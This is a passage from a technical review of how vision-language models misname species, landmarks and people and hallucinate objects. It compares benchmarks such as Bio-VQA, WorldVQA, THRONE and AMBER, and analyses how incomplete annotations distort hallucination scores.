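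The table shows what a model might write about the sparrow:

| Output | What is wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "a bird" | Nothing, though it isn't specific | None |
| "a finch" | A real bird has the wrong name | Misclassification |
| A Latin name that no species has | A real bird has a name that refers to nothing | Invented name |
| "a house sparrow, native to Australia" | The name is right but the fact is wrong | Missing or unrecalled knowledge |
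| "a house sparrow beside a cat" | There is no cat | Object hallucination |

The boundary between misclassification and hallucination is not sharp. A strict reader could also call "a finch on the fence" an object hallucination, because it claims that a finch is present when there is none. The difference from the robin is that a real bird prompted the word "finch".

Researchers differ on which errors count as hallucinations. POPE counts only objects that are absent from the image. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also uses "hallucination" for a wrong name that a model gives instead of admitting ignorance, which would include "finch". Li and colleagues' study of logos counts even a correct brand name as a hallucination if the model reports it as visible text on a wordless logo. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests "fine-grained" hallucination, meaning false details about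 objects, attributes and relations rather than species. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by the step at which the model fails, without having to define which ones are hallucinations.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score answers that are true but vague. Zhou and colleagues mark "dog" as wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise, since otherwise a model could avoid the question. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead places each answer on the tree of life, which distinguishes answers that are correct but too general, such as "moth" for a yellow-shouldered slug moth, from incorrect ones, such as "sparrow" for a meadow pipit.

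Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, turn this idea into a score called Wu–Palmer similarity:

$$\text{wup}(\hat{y}, y) = \frac{2\,\text{depth}(\ell)}{\text{depth}(\hat{y}) + \text{depth}(y)}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's answer, *y* is the correct one and *ℓ* is the smallest group that contains both. Suppose depth runs from 1 for a kingdom to 7 for a species. House sparrows and goldfinches belong to different families of the same order, which has depth 4, so calling a sparrow a goldfinch scores 8/14, or 0.57. Calling it a "bird" names only its class, which has depth 3, and scores 6/10, or 0.60, slightly more than naming the wrong species. The formula can't be used when a model reports a bird on an empty fence, because there is no correct species to compare with the answer.

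### Species

Rayeed and colleagues built Bio-VQA, a benchmark in which models name an organism at several taxonomic ranks. They tested 18 open-weight VLMs on 100,000 images chosen from ten groups of organisms. The table compares the models' average accuracy with that of a rule that always gives the most common answer, whatever the image, and that of BioCLIP-2, a model built for identifying species.

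| Rank | VLM average | Most common answer | BioCLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Class | 54.5% | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| Family | 38.2% | 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | 12.3% | 0.1% | 54.4% |

Half the images show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, which is why the simple rule does so well at the phylum rank. BioCLIP-2 has an advantage over the VLMs because it trained on the collection these images come from and chooses from a fixed list of names, while the VLMs write their own. Larger VLMs did better mainly at the coarse ranks. InternVL3's 38-billion-parameter version scored 18.7 points higher than its 8-billion-parameter version at class, but only 6.5 points higher at scientific name.

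When Rayeed and colleagues asked models for an organism's common name, the models gave it 3.9% of the time, but they picked the right name from four options 64.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't retrieve it without options. That conclusion may be too generous, because the wrong options were drawn at random from the same taxonomic class. For a house sparrow, the wrong options might be a penguin, an owl and a flamingo, so a model that recognises only a small brown songbird could still choose correctly. The 3.9% may also be too low. Models gave the scientific name three times as often, which suggests that exact matching rejected some valid common names.

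*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), a study of VLMs small enough to run on local devices, found a similar pattern. Accuracy was 37% to 44% for species and 77% to 80% for order. Some errors were mix-ups between close relatives. The models correctly identified only 3.1% of mule deer and tended to confuse them with another deer of the same genus. Aardvarks have no obvious lookalike, but the models correctly identified only 17.1% of them, and the wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. That looks more like missing knowledge than a failure to distinguish two species.

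The same study measured how often models invent names. Of 1,949 open answers, apparently all wrong, 90.0% named a real species, 6.3% combined a real genus with a species name that doesn't exist, and 3.3% used an invented genus. Gemma3 4B invented names three to eight times as often as any of the Qwen3-VL models. An invented name can be detected without looking at the image, by searching for it in a taxonomic database.

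*Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often name a species correctly and then put it in the wrong higher group. Such a model has recognised the animal but lacks, or fails to use, a fact about how biologists classify it.

*TerraIncognita* (2025) includes species that scientists haven't described yet. Any species name is wrong for these organisms, so the right answer is "Unknown". The paper calls a typical error "taxonomic overreach", in which a model names a species when the picture supports only a broader group.

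Bio-VQA also tests whether models can recognize individual animals, which rarely have names. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same whale shark, beluga, hyena, leopard or zebra. On randomly chosen pairs, the models' average accuracy was 55.8%, where chance is 50%. Rayeed and colleagues then used pairs in which different animals looked alike or the same animal looked different, and 17 of the 18 models did worse than chance. MegaDescriptor, a specialist program, failed in the same way on the zebras. The models' answers evidently depended more on pose, lighting and background than on the animals' markings.

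### Landmarks, brands and Wikipedia entities

Wikipedia's list of names is much longer than any set of object categories. *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023) introduced OVEN, which combines 14 older datasets and links their labels to Wikipedia. A system must choose among 6,063,945 entities, including landmarks, species, vehicles and ordinary objects. *A Generative Approach for Wikipedia-Scale Visual Entity Recognition* (2024) reported 31.5% accuracy on entities that appeared in OVEN's training data and 17.7% on entities that didn't. The difference gives a rough idea of how much accuracy depends on having seen labelled pictures of an entity.

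Later work on OVEN, including *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (2025) and *WikiCLIP* (2026), still reports seen and unseen entities separately. *WikiCLIP* uses a shorter list of 2 million entities, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 2024 results. *M3-VQA* (2026) points out that OVEN has no images with several named entities. Captions of real scenes often need more than one name, and a model can give the right names but attach them to the wrong objects.

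*WorldVQA* tests chat models without a list of answers. Its 3,500 questions ask for the name of something in a picture, and the pictures contain no text that would give the answer away. The scores below are F-scores, which combine accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions a model attempted:

| Model | Nature | Landmarks and places | Brands and logos | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
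| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.1 | 44.7 | 52.4 | not reported |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 52.6 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 47.6 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 39.1 | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.1 | 24.8 | 22.3 | 26.2 |

Four of the five models did better on brands than on nature. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because brands are more common in web training data. They also report that models often answered "flower" when asked for a species, so some of the low nature scores come from vague answers rather than false ones. No model got more than half of all the questions right in January 2026, but newer models have since come out. The questions are also harder than a random sample would be, because the researchers discarded any that all five of their screening models could answer. Zhou and colleagues work at Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5.

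Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for errors on very recent entities. *Worldwide LiveVQA* collected 171,000 visual entities from news, videos and academic sites published between August and December 2025. Without a search tool, the 15 models it tested scored close to chance.

### People, and models that decline to name them

*WorldVQA* reports no scores in its people category for the closed models because they refused to answer so often. It also excludes the category from every model's overall average, since a refusal based on privacy rules doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. The public release omits the category for copyright reasons.

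Some models do name people but misidentify some of them. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) showed InternVL3.5-14B four pictures each of several celebrities. The model named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly every time, but never Lionel Messi. It called Messi Cristiano Ronaldo twice and named an actor and an American football player for the other two pictures. For two of the pictures of Ronaldo, it answered that it couldn't identify the person.

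An answer like that could mean that the model doesn't know the face, isn't sure enough to answer, or has been trained not to name people. Scoring rules often can't separate these cases. *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy benchmark, counts an answer as a refusal if the model says it cannot answer, and counts everything else as an attempt, including irrelevant answers and wrong ones, such as calling Messi "Ronaldo". A model that says it cannot answer because it doesn't know the face is therefore counted as refusing.

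An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose two models can each recognise the same 60 of 100 faces. Model A always gives a name, while Model B usually declines:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy, all faces | Accuracy, attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60 |
| Model B | 27 | 3 | 70 | 27% | 90% | 42 |

Model A looks better on overall accuracy and F-score, and Model B looks better on attempted faces. Model A misnames 40 people, compared with three for Model B. None of these figures shows that the models recognise the same number of faces.

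*Polytropos* (2026), which studies descriptions of cultural objects, reports two figures that would help here: the percentage of all images for which a model claims to recognise the object, and the percentage for which it identifies the object correctly. The difference is the percentage of images given a wrong name. A model that claimed 100% and got 60% right would misname 40%, while one that claimed 30% and got 27% right would misname 3%.

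A test can also avoid asking for a name. *FaceXBench* (2025) includes questions about which pair of photographs shows the same celebrity. A model that declines to name people might still answer these questions, but it could do so by comparing the faces without recognizing the celebrity.

### Recognising an entity and recalling facts about it

Answering a question like "In which country is this glacier?" takes two steps, which researchers call hops. The model must identify the glacier from the image, then recall where it is. A wrong name is an error in the first step, but a wrong fact can come from an error in either step.

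Older evidence suggests that the vision encoder's output contains some distinctions that the full VLM doesn't use. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) tested 12 VLMs on multiple-choice questions about species and other fine categories. CLIP models, which score how well a text fits an image, did far better than the VLMs, even though the VLMs' own vision encoders came from CLIP models.

Other studies examine what happens after a model has recognised something. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced PopVQA, a dataset built from pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. The study kept only entities that a model could name, then asked for facts about each one, with either its picture or its name in the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 45.3% of the time with the name and 27.6%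 with the picture. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2-VL, which scored 47.6% with the name and 43.3% with the picture.

To find when an entity's identity leaves the image tokens, Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA on two pictures and copied the image tokens' hidden states from one run into the other. The model named the entity in the copied picture if the copying happened at an early layer, but still named the original entity if it happened at a late one, because that information had already left the image tokens. The switch came at layer 20 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and at layers 17 and 24 in two related models. The researchers suggest that this leaves too few layers for recalling a fact about the entity. They also found that models asked for someone's spouse or parent often named the person in the picture, as if they had identified the person but not recalled the relative.

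Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, give a more specific explanation. When a language model reads a name, its early layers start retrieving facts at the tokens of that name. In LLaVA, the identity forms in later layers, after the computation has passed the ones that would retrieve the facts. They tested 14 VLMs on things each model had identified correctly, and 11 recalled facts less well from pictures than from text. These are some of the results:

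| Model | Name in text | Picture | Picture, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 46% |

Reasoning before answering usually helped. This fits the explanation, since a model that writes down the name can then read it as text. However, reasoning also somewhat improved the text-only results.

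Venhoff and colleagues also tested three LLaVA models on 100 questions each that the original language model answered correctly and the VLM didn't. They inserted values from the language model's early layers, computed from the written name, into the VLM, which corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the same values at random positions corrected 16%, so nearly half the improvement didn't depend on where they were inserted. As further evidence, classifiers trained on each layer could identify objects from the early layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from the middle and later layers of the LLaVA models. These classifiers used 50 ordinary ImageNet categories, so they don't show directly when a model identifies a particular glacier or person.

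Both studies deliberately exclude entities that the model can't name, so they explain why a VLM might name a glacier correctly and put it in the wrong country, but not why it would call a sparrow a finch.

### How many errors come from recognition?

Two newer studies include both steps and reach very different estimates. Vo and colleagues asked four VLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters about species and about PopVQA's entities. If a model could confirm the right name and reject three wrong ones, they counted the entity as recognised. If it then got the fact wrong, they asked again with the name in the question. The table gives the range across the four models, as a share of all questions:

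| Outcome | Species | People, landmarks, logos, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognise the entity | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even with the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |
| Recognised it, and was right only with the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |

By this count, recognition accounts for at most about a third of any model's errors. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute 76.3% of errors to recognition, averaged over four newer models that reason before answering. When they gave the models the entity's name, 84.9% of those errors disappeared.

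The two studies disagree partly because they define recognition differently. Vo and colleagues chose their wrong names at random from the same broad type, such as other mammals, so a model could pass by telling a deer from a bat, a whale and a mouse without knowing the species of deer. Min and colleagues set a harder test, using a language model to read each model's reasoning and check whether it had settled on the right entity. The studies also used different questions and models. In Vo and colleagues' test, knowing the name often didn't help, so the models they tested probably lacked many of the facts, especially about species.

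Refusals could distort these figures too. Celebrities make up 64% of PopVQA's entities, and a model that declined to confirm a name would count as not recognising the person. *SimpleVQA* (2025) has a similar problem. It follows each wrong answer with a simpler question about what the image shows, and attributes a second failure to poor understanding of the image.

Min and colleagues also tested what helps a model recognise an entity. They took questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time and inserted a sentence into its reasoning just before it first proposed a wrong name. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the image raised it by 2.1. The models must therefore have had some of the knowledge they needed. But the inserted details came from a stronger model that had the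 answer, and the researchers kept only those from which another model could work out the name without the picture. Training Qwen3.5-4B to mention such details itself raised its average accuracy at naming entities by less, from 32.6% to 34.5%.

### Language priors and wrong names

Researchers working with COCO usually attribute an invented bench to the model's association of benches with skateboarders. Such associations can also produce a wrong name. If a model identifies someone only as a famous footballer, "Cristiano Ronaldo" is a likely guess. In an example from Min and colleagues, a model correctly described an aerial view of a brick campus with a white domed stadium, then identified it as the University of Northern Iowa, which fitted that description. The stadium was the Carrier Dome at Syracuse University.

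In the failures that Venhoff and colleagues studied, by contrast, the language model produces the fact when prompted with the entity's name, but the VLM doesn't retrieve it from a picture. Language priors may influence what the VLM writes instead, but they don't explain why it fails to retrieve the fact. Reducing the language model's influence on the answer could even do harm here, because the fact is stored in the language model.

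Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of their four models could answer with a blank white image. This filter and a rule against yes-or-no and either-or questions cut the species questions from 4,400 to 2,116. The remaining questions need the picture, but a wrong answer can still be a guess from general knowledge. Researchers could test for this by comparing how common the wrong and correct names are in the training text. If models guess from expectation, the wrong names should tend to be more common, as when a model calls a rare finch a sparrow. If they confuse entities that look alike, they should mistake the common one for the rare one about as often as the reverse.

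## Benchmarks built on larger object vocabularies

If a VLM describes a living room and mentions a guitar, scoring that word requires knowing whether the picture contains one. A guitar label confirms the mention, but a missing label shows a hallucination only if someone looked for guitars in that picture and found none. COCO's workers looked for all eighty categories in every image. Doing the same for 1,000 categories across the 164,000 images of COCO's 2017 release would take 164 million judgments, even with only one annotator per image.

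### What missing labels do to a score

Let *p* be the share of a model's mentions that are correct, and let *r* be the annotation's recall, the share of correctly mentioned objects that have a label. A scorer that treats every unlabeled object as absent counts false mentions as hallucinations, along with true mentions of objects the annotators missed.

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-p) + p(1-r) = 1 - pr$$

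The table shows the effect on a model whose true error rate is 10%:

| Annotation recall | Measured hallucination rate | Share of "hallucinations" that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.9% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 14.5% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 19.0% | 47% |
| 0.70 | 37.0% | 73% |

Missing labels also make differences between models look smaller. If a second model is right 97% of the time, it makes less than a third as many errors as the first. But at a recall of 0.7, its measured error rate would be 32%, compared with 37% for the first.

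Missing annotations can even reverse the ranking of two models, because annotation recall depends on which objects a model mentions. Annotators rarely miss a dog but may well miss a coaster. Suppose Model A is right about 90% of the objects it mentions and sticks to obvious ones, for which recall is 0.95. Model B is right about 95% but mentions more obscure objects, for which recall is 0.85. The measured hallucination rates are 14.5% for Model A and about 19% for Model B, so the more accurate model gets the worse score.

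### Four datasets and how they establish absence

Four well-known datasets have larger object vocabularies than COCO. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) relabels COCO's photographs with a much larger vocabulary. *Objects365* and *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) each use a separate collection of photographs. In *Visual Genome* (2016), crowd workers describe objects and relationships in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

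| Dataset | Object categories | Images | Evidence that an object is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVIS | 1,203 in version 1 | COCO's | Annotators confirm absence in a sample of images per category |
| Objects365 | 365 | Its own, over 600,000 for training | Annotators aim to label every category present in each image |
| Open Images V4 | 600 with boxes, 19,800 concepts with image-level labels | 9.2 million from Flickr | Annotators confirm or reject selected labels |
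| Visual Genome | No fixed list | Largely shared with COCO | None |

LVIS is a federated dataset, meaning that annotators check each category only in a chosen subset of the images. Each category has a positive set of images, where annotators found and outlined the object, and a negative set, where they confirmed it was absent. If a program reports the object in any other image, the report doesn't affect its score.

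To build the positive sets, annotators visited each image repeatedly, each time naming an object from a category that nobody had marked there yet. An image was finished once annotators had skipped it three times. The team ran this step twice and kept only the categories that annotators found both times. For the negative sets, the team drew random images from outside a category's positive set, showed each one to up to five annotators, and rejected any image in which one of them saw the object. This continued until the negative set reached 1% of the dataset.

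With 1,203 categories, that target is about 12 confirmed absences per image. In the 5,000 images that Gupta and colleagues analysed, annotators also labelled an average of 3.4 categories as present. A typical image therefore has a reliable answer for about 15 of the 1,203 categories, or just over 1%.

LVIS labels an average of 3.4 categories per image, no more than the 3.5 that COCO gets from eighty categories. One reason is that the LVIS team limited each category's positive set to 1% of the images, so that frequent categories wouldn't take up most of the annotation work. People appear in 55% of COCO's labelled images, so under this limit at least 98% of the images with a person have no LVIS label for one. Because LVIS uses COCO's photographs, a scorer could take the missing labels for people and the other COCO categories from COCO, but COCO has no labels for the remaining 1,100 or so LVIS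 categories.

Treating LVIS as exhaustive would therefore greatly inflate a hallucination score. In *CLOSE*'s test on AMBER images, Qwen3-VL-8B named about 12 objects per image. If a scorer compared captions like these with 3.4 labels per image and counted every other object as absent, the measured hallucination rate would be at least 72%, however accurate the captions were. *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022) nevertheless describes LVIS as ideally exhaustive for its own purposes. It acknowledges that some unlabelled objects end up as background, which may be tolerable when training a segmentation program.

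The names in a longer list also overlap. A toy deer is both a toy and a deer, and a car is also a vehicle. *GLIPv2* (2022), which tests a detection model on LVIS, notes that one object can belong to several LVIS categories. LVIS uses word senses from the dictionary database WordNet as its categories, so exact synonyms such as "backpack" and "rucksack" share one category. To handle broader and narrower names, it relies on its federated design, scoring a "car" only in images that annotators have checked for cars.

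Gupta and colleagues tested this design with three detectors trained on COCO. The weakest had an average precision of 38.2 with COCO's labels and 38.8 with LVIS's labels for the same categories, and the other two also scored about the same with both. Sparse labels are evidently enough for a sound test of a detector, which has to look for every category in every image. But a VLM writing a caption chooses which objects to name, and most of them will fall outside the 1% of categories that annotators have marked as present or absent in that image.

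**Objects365** is closer to COCO. Its creators, at the Chinese company Megvii, call it the largest object detection dataset "with full annotation", and Kaul and colleagues say the aim was to label at least one example of every category present in an image. But they describe an aim rather than measured recall, and annotators have more than four times as many categories to keep in mind as with COCO. The dataset also exists in more than one size. The original paper reports 600,000 training images, while Ultralytics' documentation page, *Objects365 Dataset*, lists 1,742,289 training images and 80,000 validation images.

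**Open Images** draws its image-level labels from a list of 19,800 concepts, but its 30.1 million labels cover 9.2 million images, or just over three per image. Since version 4, it has used a federated design for its object boxes, as LVIS does. Gupta and colleagues note that, unlike LVIS, Open Images uses image classifiers to select the images for annotation. If a classifier suggests a label and a person rejects it, the absent object probably resembles something in the picture. Such an absence makes a harder test question than one from LVIS, which picks images at random.

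**Visual Genome** is the least suitable for proving absence. Its free-form names cover far more kinds of object than a fixed list, but an image with no "lamp" label may still contain a lamp, possibly under another name. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Visual Genome has a sparse average of 1.5 relationships per subject, and uses another dataset for its questions about positions. It also replaces COCO's labels with a re-annotated version, COCO-ReM, because COCO misses some individual objects. Those gaps affect counting more than presence, since one labelled book is enough to show that an image contains books.

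### THRONE: asking a language model what a caption claims

THRONE, the benchmark by Kaul and colleagues, scores free-form descriptions of images from COCO and Objects365. It keeps a fixed list of categories but replaces CHAIR's word matching with a language model that reads the whole description.

1. The VLM receives an image and the instruction "Describe this image in detail."
2. A language model reads the description, without the image, and answers whether it implies that there is a person in the image, then a bicycle, and so on through every category. For COCO's 5,000 validation images and eighty categories, this makes 400,000 questions.
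3. Three language models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, answer each question in three wordings. THRONE uses the result only if all nine answers agree. For most VLMs it discarded 2% to 4% of the questions.
4. THRONE compares the remaining answers with the dataset's labels and calculates precision, the share of claimed objects that are present, and recall, the share of labelled objects that the description mentions.

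The benefit is clearest for objects that a description mentions without claiming they are present. One VLM wrote that a fruit display would be an inviting sight for shoppers. CHAIR counted "shoppers" as a hallucinated person, while THRONE didn't. Kaul and colleagues manually checked 165 descriptions and estimated that THRONE misjudges 4.3% of objects and CHAIR 8.8%. Many of THRONE's errors came from COCO's category definitions. For example, COCO includes computer monitors in its "tv" category, but a language model doesn't infer a TV from the word "monitor".

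The researchers also examined 71 claimed objects that were missing from the pictures. They judged 69 to be real hallucinations and two to be confusions between similar objects, such as a squash racket and a tennis racket. The test used COCO, whose categories mostly look quite different from one another, so confusions may be more common with a longer list that separates similar objects.

The benchmark's Objects365 evaluation used the same procedure on 5,110 images. The table shows six of the eleven models, all of them now old. The ranks are based on the benchmark's main score, which averages over categories and gives precision more weight than recall.

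| Model | Precision, COCO | Precision, Objects365 | Rank, COCO | Rank, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral | 86.8% | 58.3% | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 2 | 5 |
| InstructBLIP | 70.8% | 54.5% | 3 | 3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 81.7% | 53.0% | 4 | 6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.1% | 54.0% | 9 | 2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 55.5% | 43.7% | 10 | 10 |

Another table in the same paper gives LLaVA-Mistral's precision on COCO as 74.7%, so that figure is uncertain.

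Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two datasets and conclude that COCO is a good guide to a model's general level of hallucination. But they excluded one model as an outlier, presumably LLaVA-1.5, which rises from ninth to second place. With all eleven models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.70. Most models keep roughly the same rank, but the sample is small, and the choice of dataset greatly changes the rank of LLaVA-1.5, which much of the interpretability research on hallucination uses.

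Every model's precision was lower on Objects365 than on COCO. Missing labels could explain part of the drop. Measured precision, which is 1 minus the measured hallucination rate, equals *pr*, the model's true precision times the recall of the labels. If MiniGPT-4 were equally accurate on both datasets and COCO's recall were 0.99, recall on Objects365 would have to be 0.99 × 53.0/81.7, or 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.76 for InstructBLIP and 0.79 for LLaVA-1.5. Annotators would have had to miss 21% to 36% of the objects, which seems high for a dataset meant to be labeled completely. No single recall fits all the models, although this may be because they mention different objects. It's more likely that the models also make more errors on Objects365, by confusing similar categories or inventing objects. Independently counting the missing labels in a few hundred of these images would show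 how much of the drop comes from model errors.

### Why precision falls as the list grows

Kaul and colleagues also extended POPE to include a question about each of the eighty categories for every image, instead of six questions split evenly between present and absent objects. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%, and LLaVA-1.3's from 58.0% to 7.7%.

Most of this fall comes from asking about many more absent objects. An average COCO image has about 3.5 labelled categories, so the full list includes more than 76 absent ones. At the recall that Kaul and colleagues report, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answers "yes" about three times per image. A precision of 58.7% then implies about two false "yes" answers per image, or only about 3% of the questions about absent objects. The original POPE doesn't show this effect because it asks about so few absent objects.

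With 1,203 categories and the same rate of false "yes" answers per absent object, the model would give more than 30 false "yes" answers per image, and its precision would be below 25% even if it correctly reported ten objects. The real rate would probably be lower, since many of the added categories would be absurd in any given scene. Still, precision measures quite different things on a list of eighty categories and a list of 1,203. The rate per absent object is easier to compare, provided the absent objects are equally plausible in both tests.

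This problem is smaller for captions, because the model isn't asked about every name on the list. A longer list mainly lets the scorer check more of the caption's words.

### AMBER and CCEval

AMBER, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has about 1,000 carefully annotated images and a list of 337 objects, roughly four times as many as COCO. For each image, annotators listed the objects that are present and some absent objects that a model might hallucinate. The scorer extracts nouns from a model's description, discards those not among the 337 objects and compares the rest with the image's annotations.

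AMBER's main scores for descriptions are CHAIR and Hal, which correspond to CHAIRi and CHAIRs, and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that come from the annotators' list of plausible inventions. It also has a measure of coverage. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, report the following scores for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5:

| Model | CHAIR | Hal | Cog | CHAIR minus Cog |
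|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.9% | 36.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.9% | 28.1% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The last column gives roughly the share of mentions that are hallucinated objects the annotators did not anticipate. This share is half as large for the bigger model, while the share of hallucinated objects they did anticipate hardly changes. One comparison between two old models can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that a benchmark limited to plausible absent objects could miss some of the benefit of a larger model.

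Scores on AMBER are not directly comparable with scores on COCO. Nam and Jeong also tested the smaller model on Object HalBench, which uses COCO images and categories, and found a hallucination in 51.3% of its responses, compared with 36.8% on AMBER. AMBER's longer object list gives a scorer more chances to find an error in the same caption, so its lower rate must come from something else, such as the images, the prompts or the length of the descriptions.

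*HallE-Switch* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCEval, which scores detailed captions of 100 Visual Genome images. GPT-4 extracts the objects from each caption and matches them with the annotated ones, so the scorer needs no fixed list of synonyms. To address CHAIR's sensitivity to caption length, CCEval also reports how many of the annotated objects a caption covers and uses prompts meant to keep caption length and the number of objects similar across models.

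The benchmark's weakness is that its annotations are incomplete. If Visual Genome's workers labeled only 80% of the objects that a model correctly mentions, a model that never hallucinated would have a measured hallucination rate of 20%. Visual Genome's many labels per image reduce this problem but don't remove it, since small and background objects are easy to leave out. With only 100 images, though, people could check every flagged object by hand, which would correct most of the error.

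### Letting other models establish absence

Manual checking limits how many objects a benchmark's list can include, so several newer benchmarks use other models to determine which objects are absent. HalluScope has two vocabularies, COCO's list and names from Florence-2. For both, Khayatan and colleagues use another model, Grounding-DINO, to search each image for the named object. They record the object as absent if Grounding-DINO finds no matching region and as present if it finds one with high confidence. They use a VLM to settle the uncertain cases.

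The five tested models correctly reported 94% to 98% of the present objects with Florence-2's wider vocabulary, about the same as with COCO's. But all five were worse at rejecting randomly chosen absent objects, by 2 to 4 points for four of them and 9 points for Molmo-7B-D. Missing labels are unlikely to explain a drop that large in one model, because a random object from a long list is rarely in the picture. Molmo-7B-D seems to answer "yes" more readily when the name is less common, although Florence-2's names may also be vaguer or harder to interpret.

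DASH (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches a very large collection of web images, rather than a labelled dataset, for pictures that make a VLM report an absent object. One version has a language model write search queries for misleading scenes. The other generates artificial images optimised to make the VLM answer "yes" while an object detector finds nothing, then retrieves real photographs that resemble them. DASH keeps the retrieved photographs that have the same effect and groups similar ones. For 380 object classes and three VLMs, this produced more than 19,000 groups containing about 950,000 images.

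These groups show that some errors are systematic, since the same kind of picture repeatedly triggers the same false answer. They can also reveal associations that a test on COCO photographs would miss because COCO has no such pictures. But DASH selects images because they trigger errors, so its results don't show how often a model hallucinates on ordinary photographs. If the detector misses an object that the VLM correctly reports, DASH will also wrongly count the answer as a hallucination. This is a particular risk because a search through millions of images will find many of the rare cases in which the detector fails.

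ODE (Tu, Hu and Sang, 2024) creates new images from a graph of objects, their attributes and the associations between them. It picks combinations from the graph and uses an image generator to produce the scenes. The combinations range from common pairs to rare ones and pairs that don't normally occur together. New images can't have been in a VLM's training data, which is an advantage over COCO. However, the generator may add objects that aren't in the prompt. A prompt for a kitchen with a toaster could easily produce a kettle as well, so the prompt alone doesn't prove that the image has no kettle.

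A benchmark can add new subject matter without adding everyday objects. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) extends hallucination tests to diseases in chest X-rays, where most of the eleven models tested scored close to chance, but takes its everyday objects from COCO. Its 90,000 items come from 3,000 pairs of an image and a COCO object and 3,000 pairs of an X-ray and a disease, with 15 prompts for each pair.

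### Frequent and rare categories

Most categories in a larger vocabulary appear in few images. LVIS calls a category rare if it appears in at most ten training images, common if it appears in 11 to 100, and frequent if it appears in more. In the dataset's first public release, about three-quarters of the categories appeared in 100 training images or fewer. If models hallucinate rarer objects at a different rate from frequent ones, scores on COCO's everyday objects won't generalize to larger vocabularies.

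THRONE provides indirect evidence about rare objects because it averages precision in two ways. Overall precision counts every claimed object equally, so frequent categories dominate it. Class-wise precision averages the precision of each category, so the toaster category has as much weight as the person category. If claims about rare objects were less reliable, class-wise precision should be lower than overall precision.

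| Model | COCO, overall | COCO, class-wise | Objects365, overall | Objects365, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55.5 | 66.3 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 70.8 | 77.2 | 54.5 | 53.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.1 | 69.9 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 53.0 | 49.9 |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 57.6 | 52.6 |

On COCO, class-wise precision was higher than overall precision for five of the eleven models and lower for six. On Objects365, it was lower for eight, though often by only a point or less. Claims about rare categories therefore seem slightly less reliable with the longer category list, but the gap is neither large nor consistent. Class-wise recall on Objects365, however, was lower than overall recall for all eleven models, which suggests that they tend not to mention rare objects that are present. This supports the idea that rare categories produce few hallucinations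 partly because models seldom mention them.

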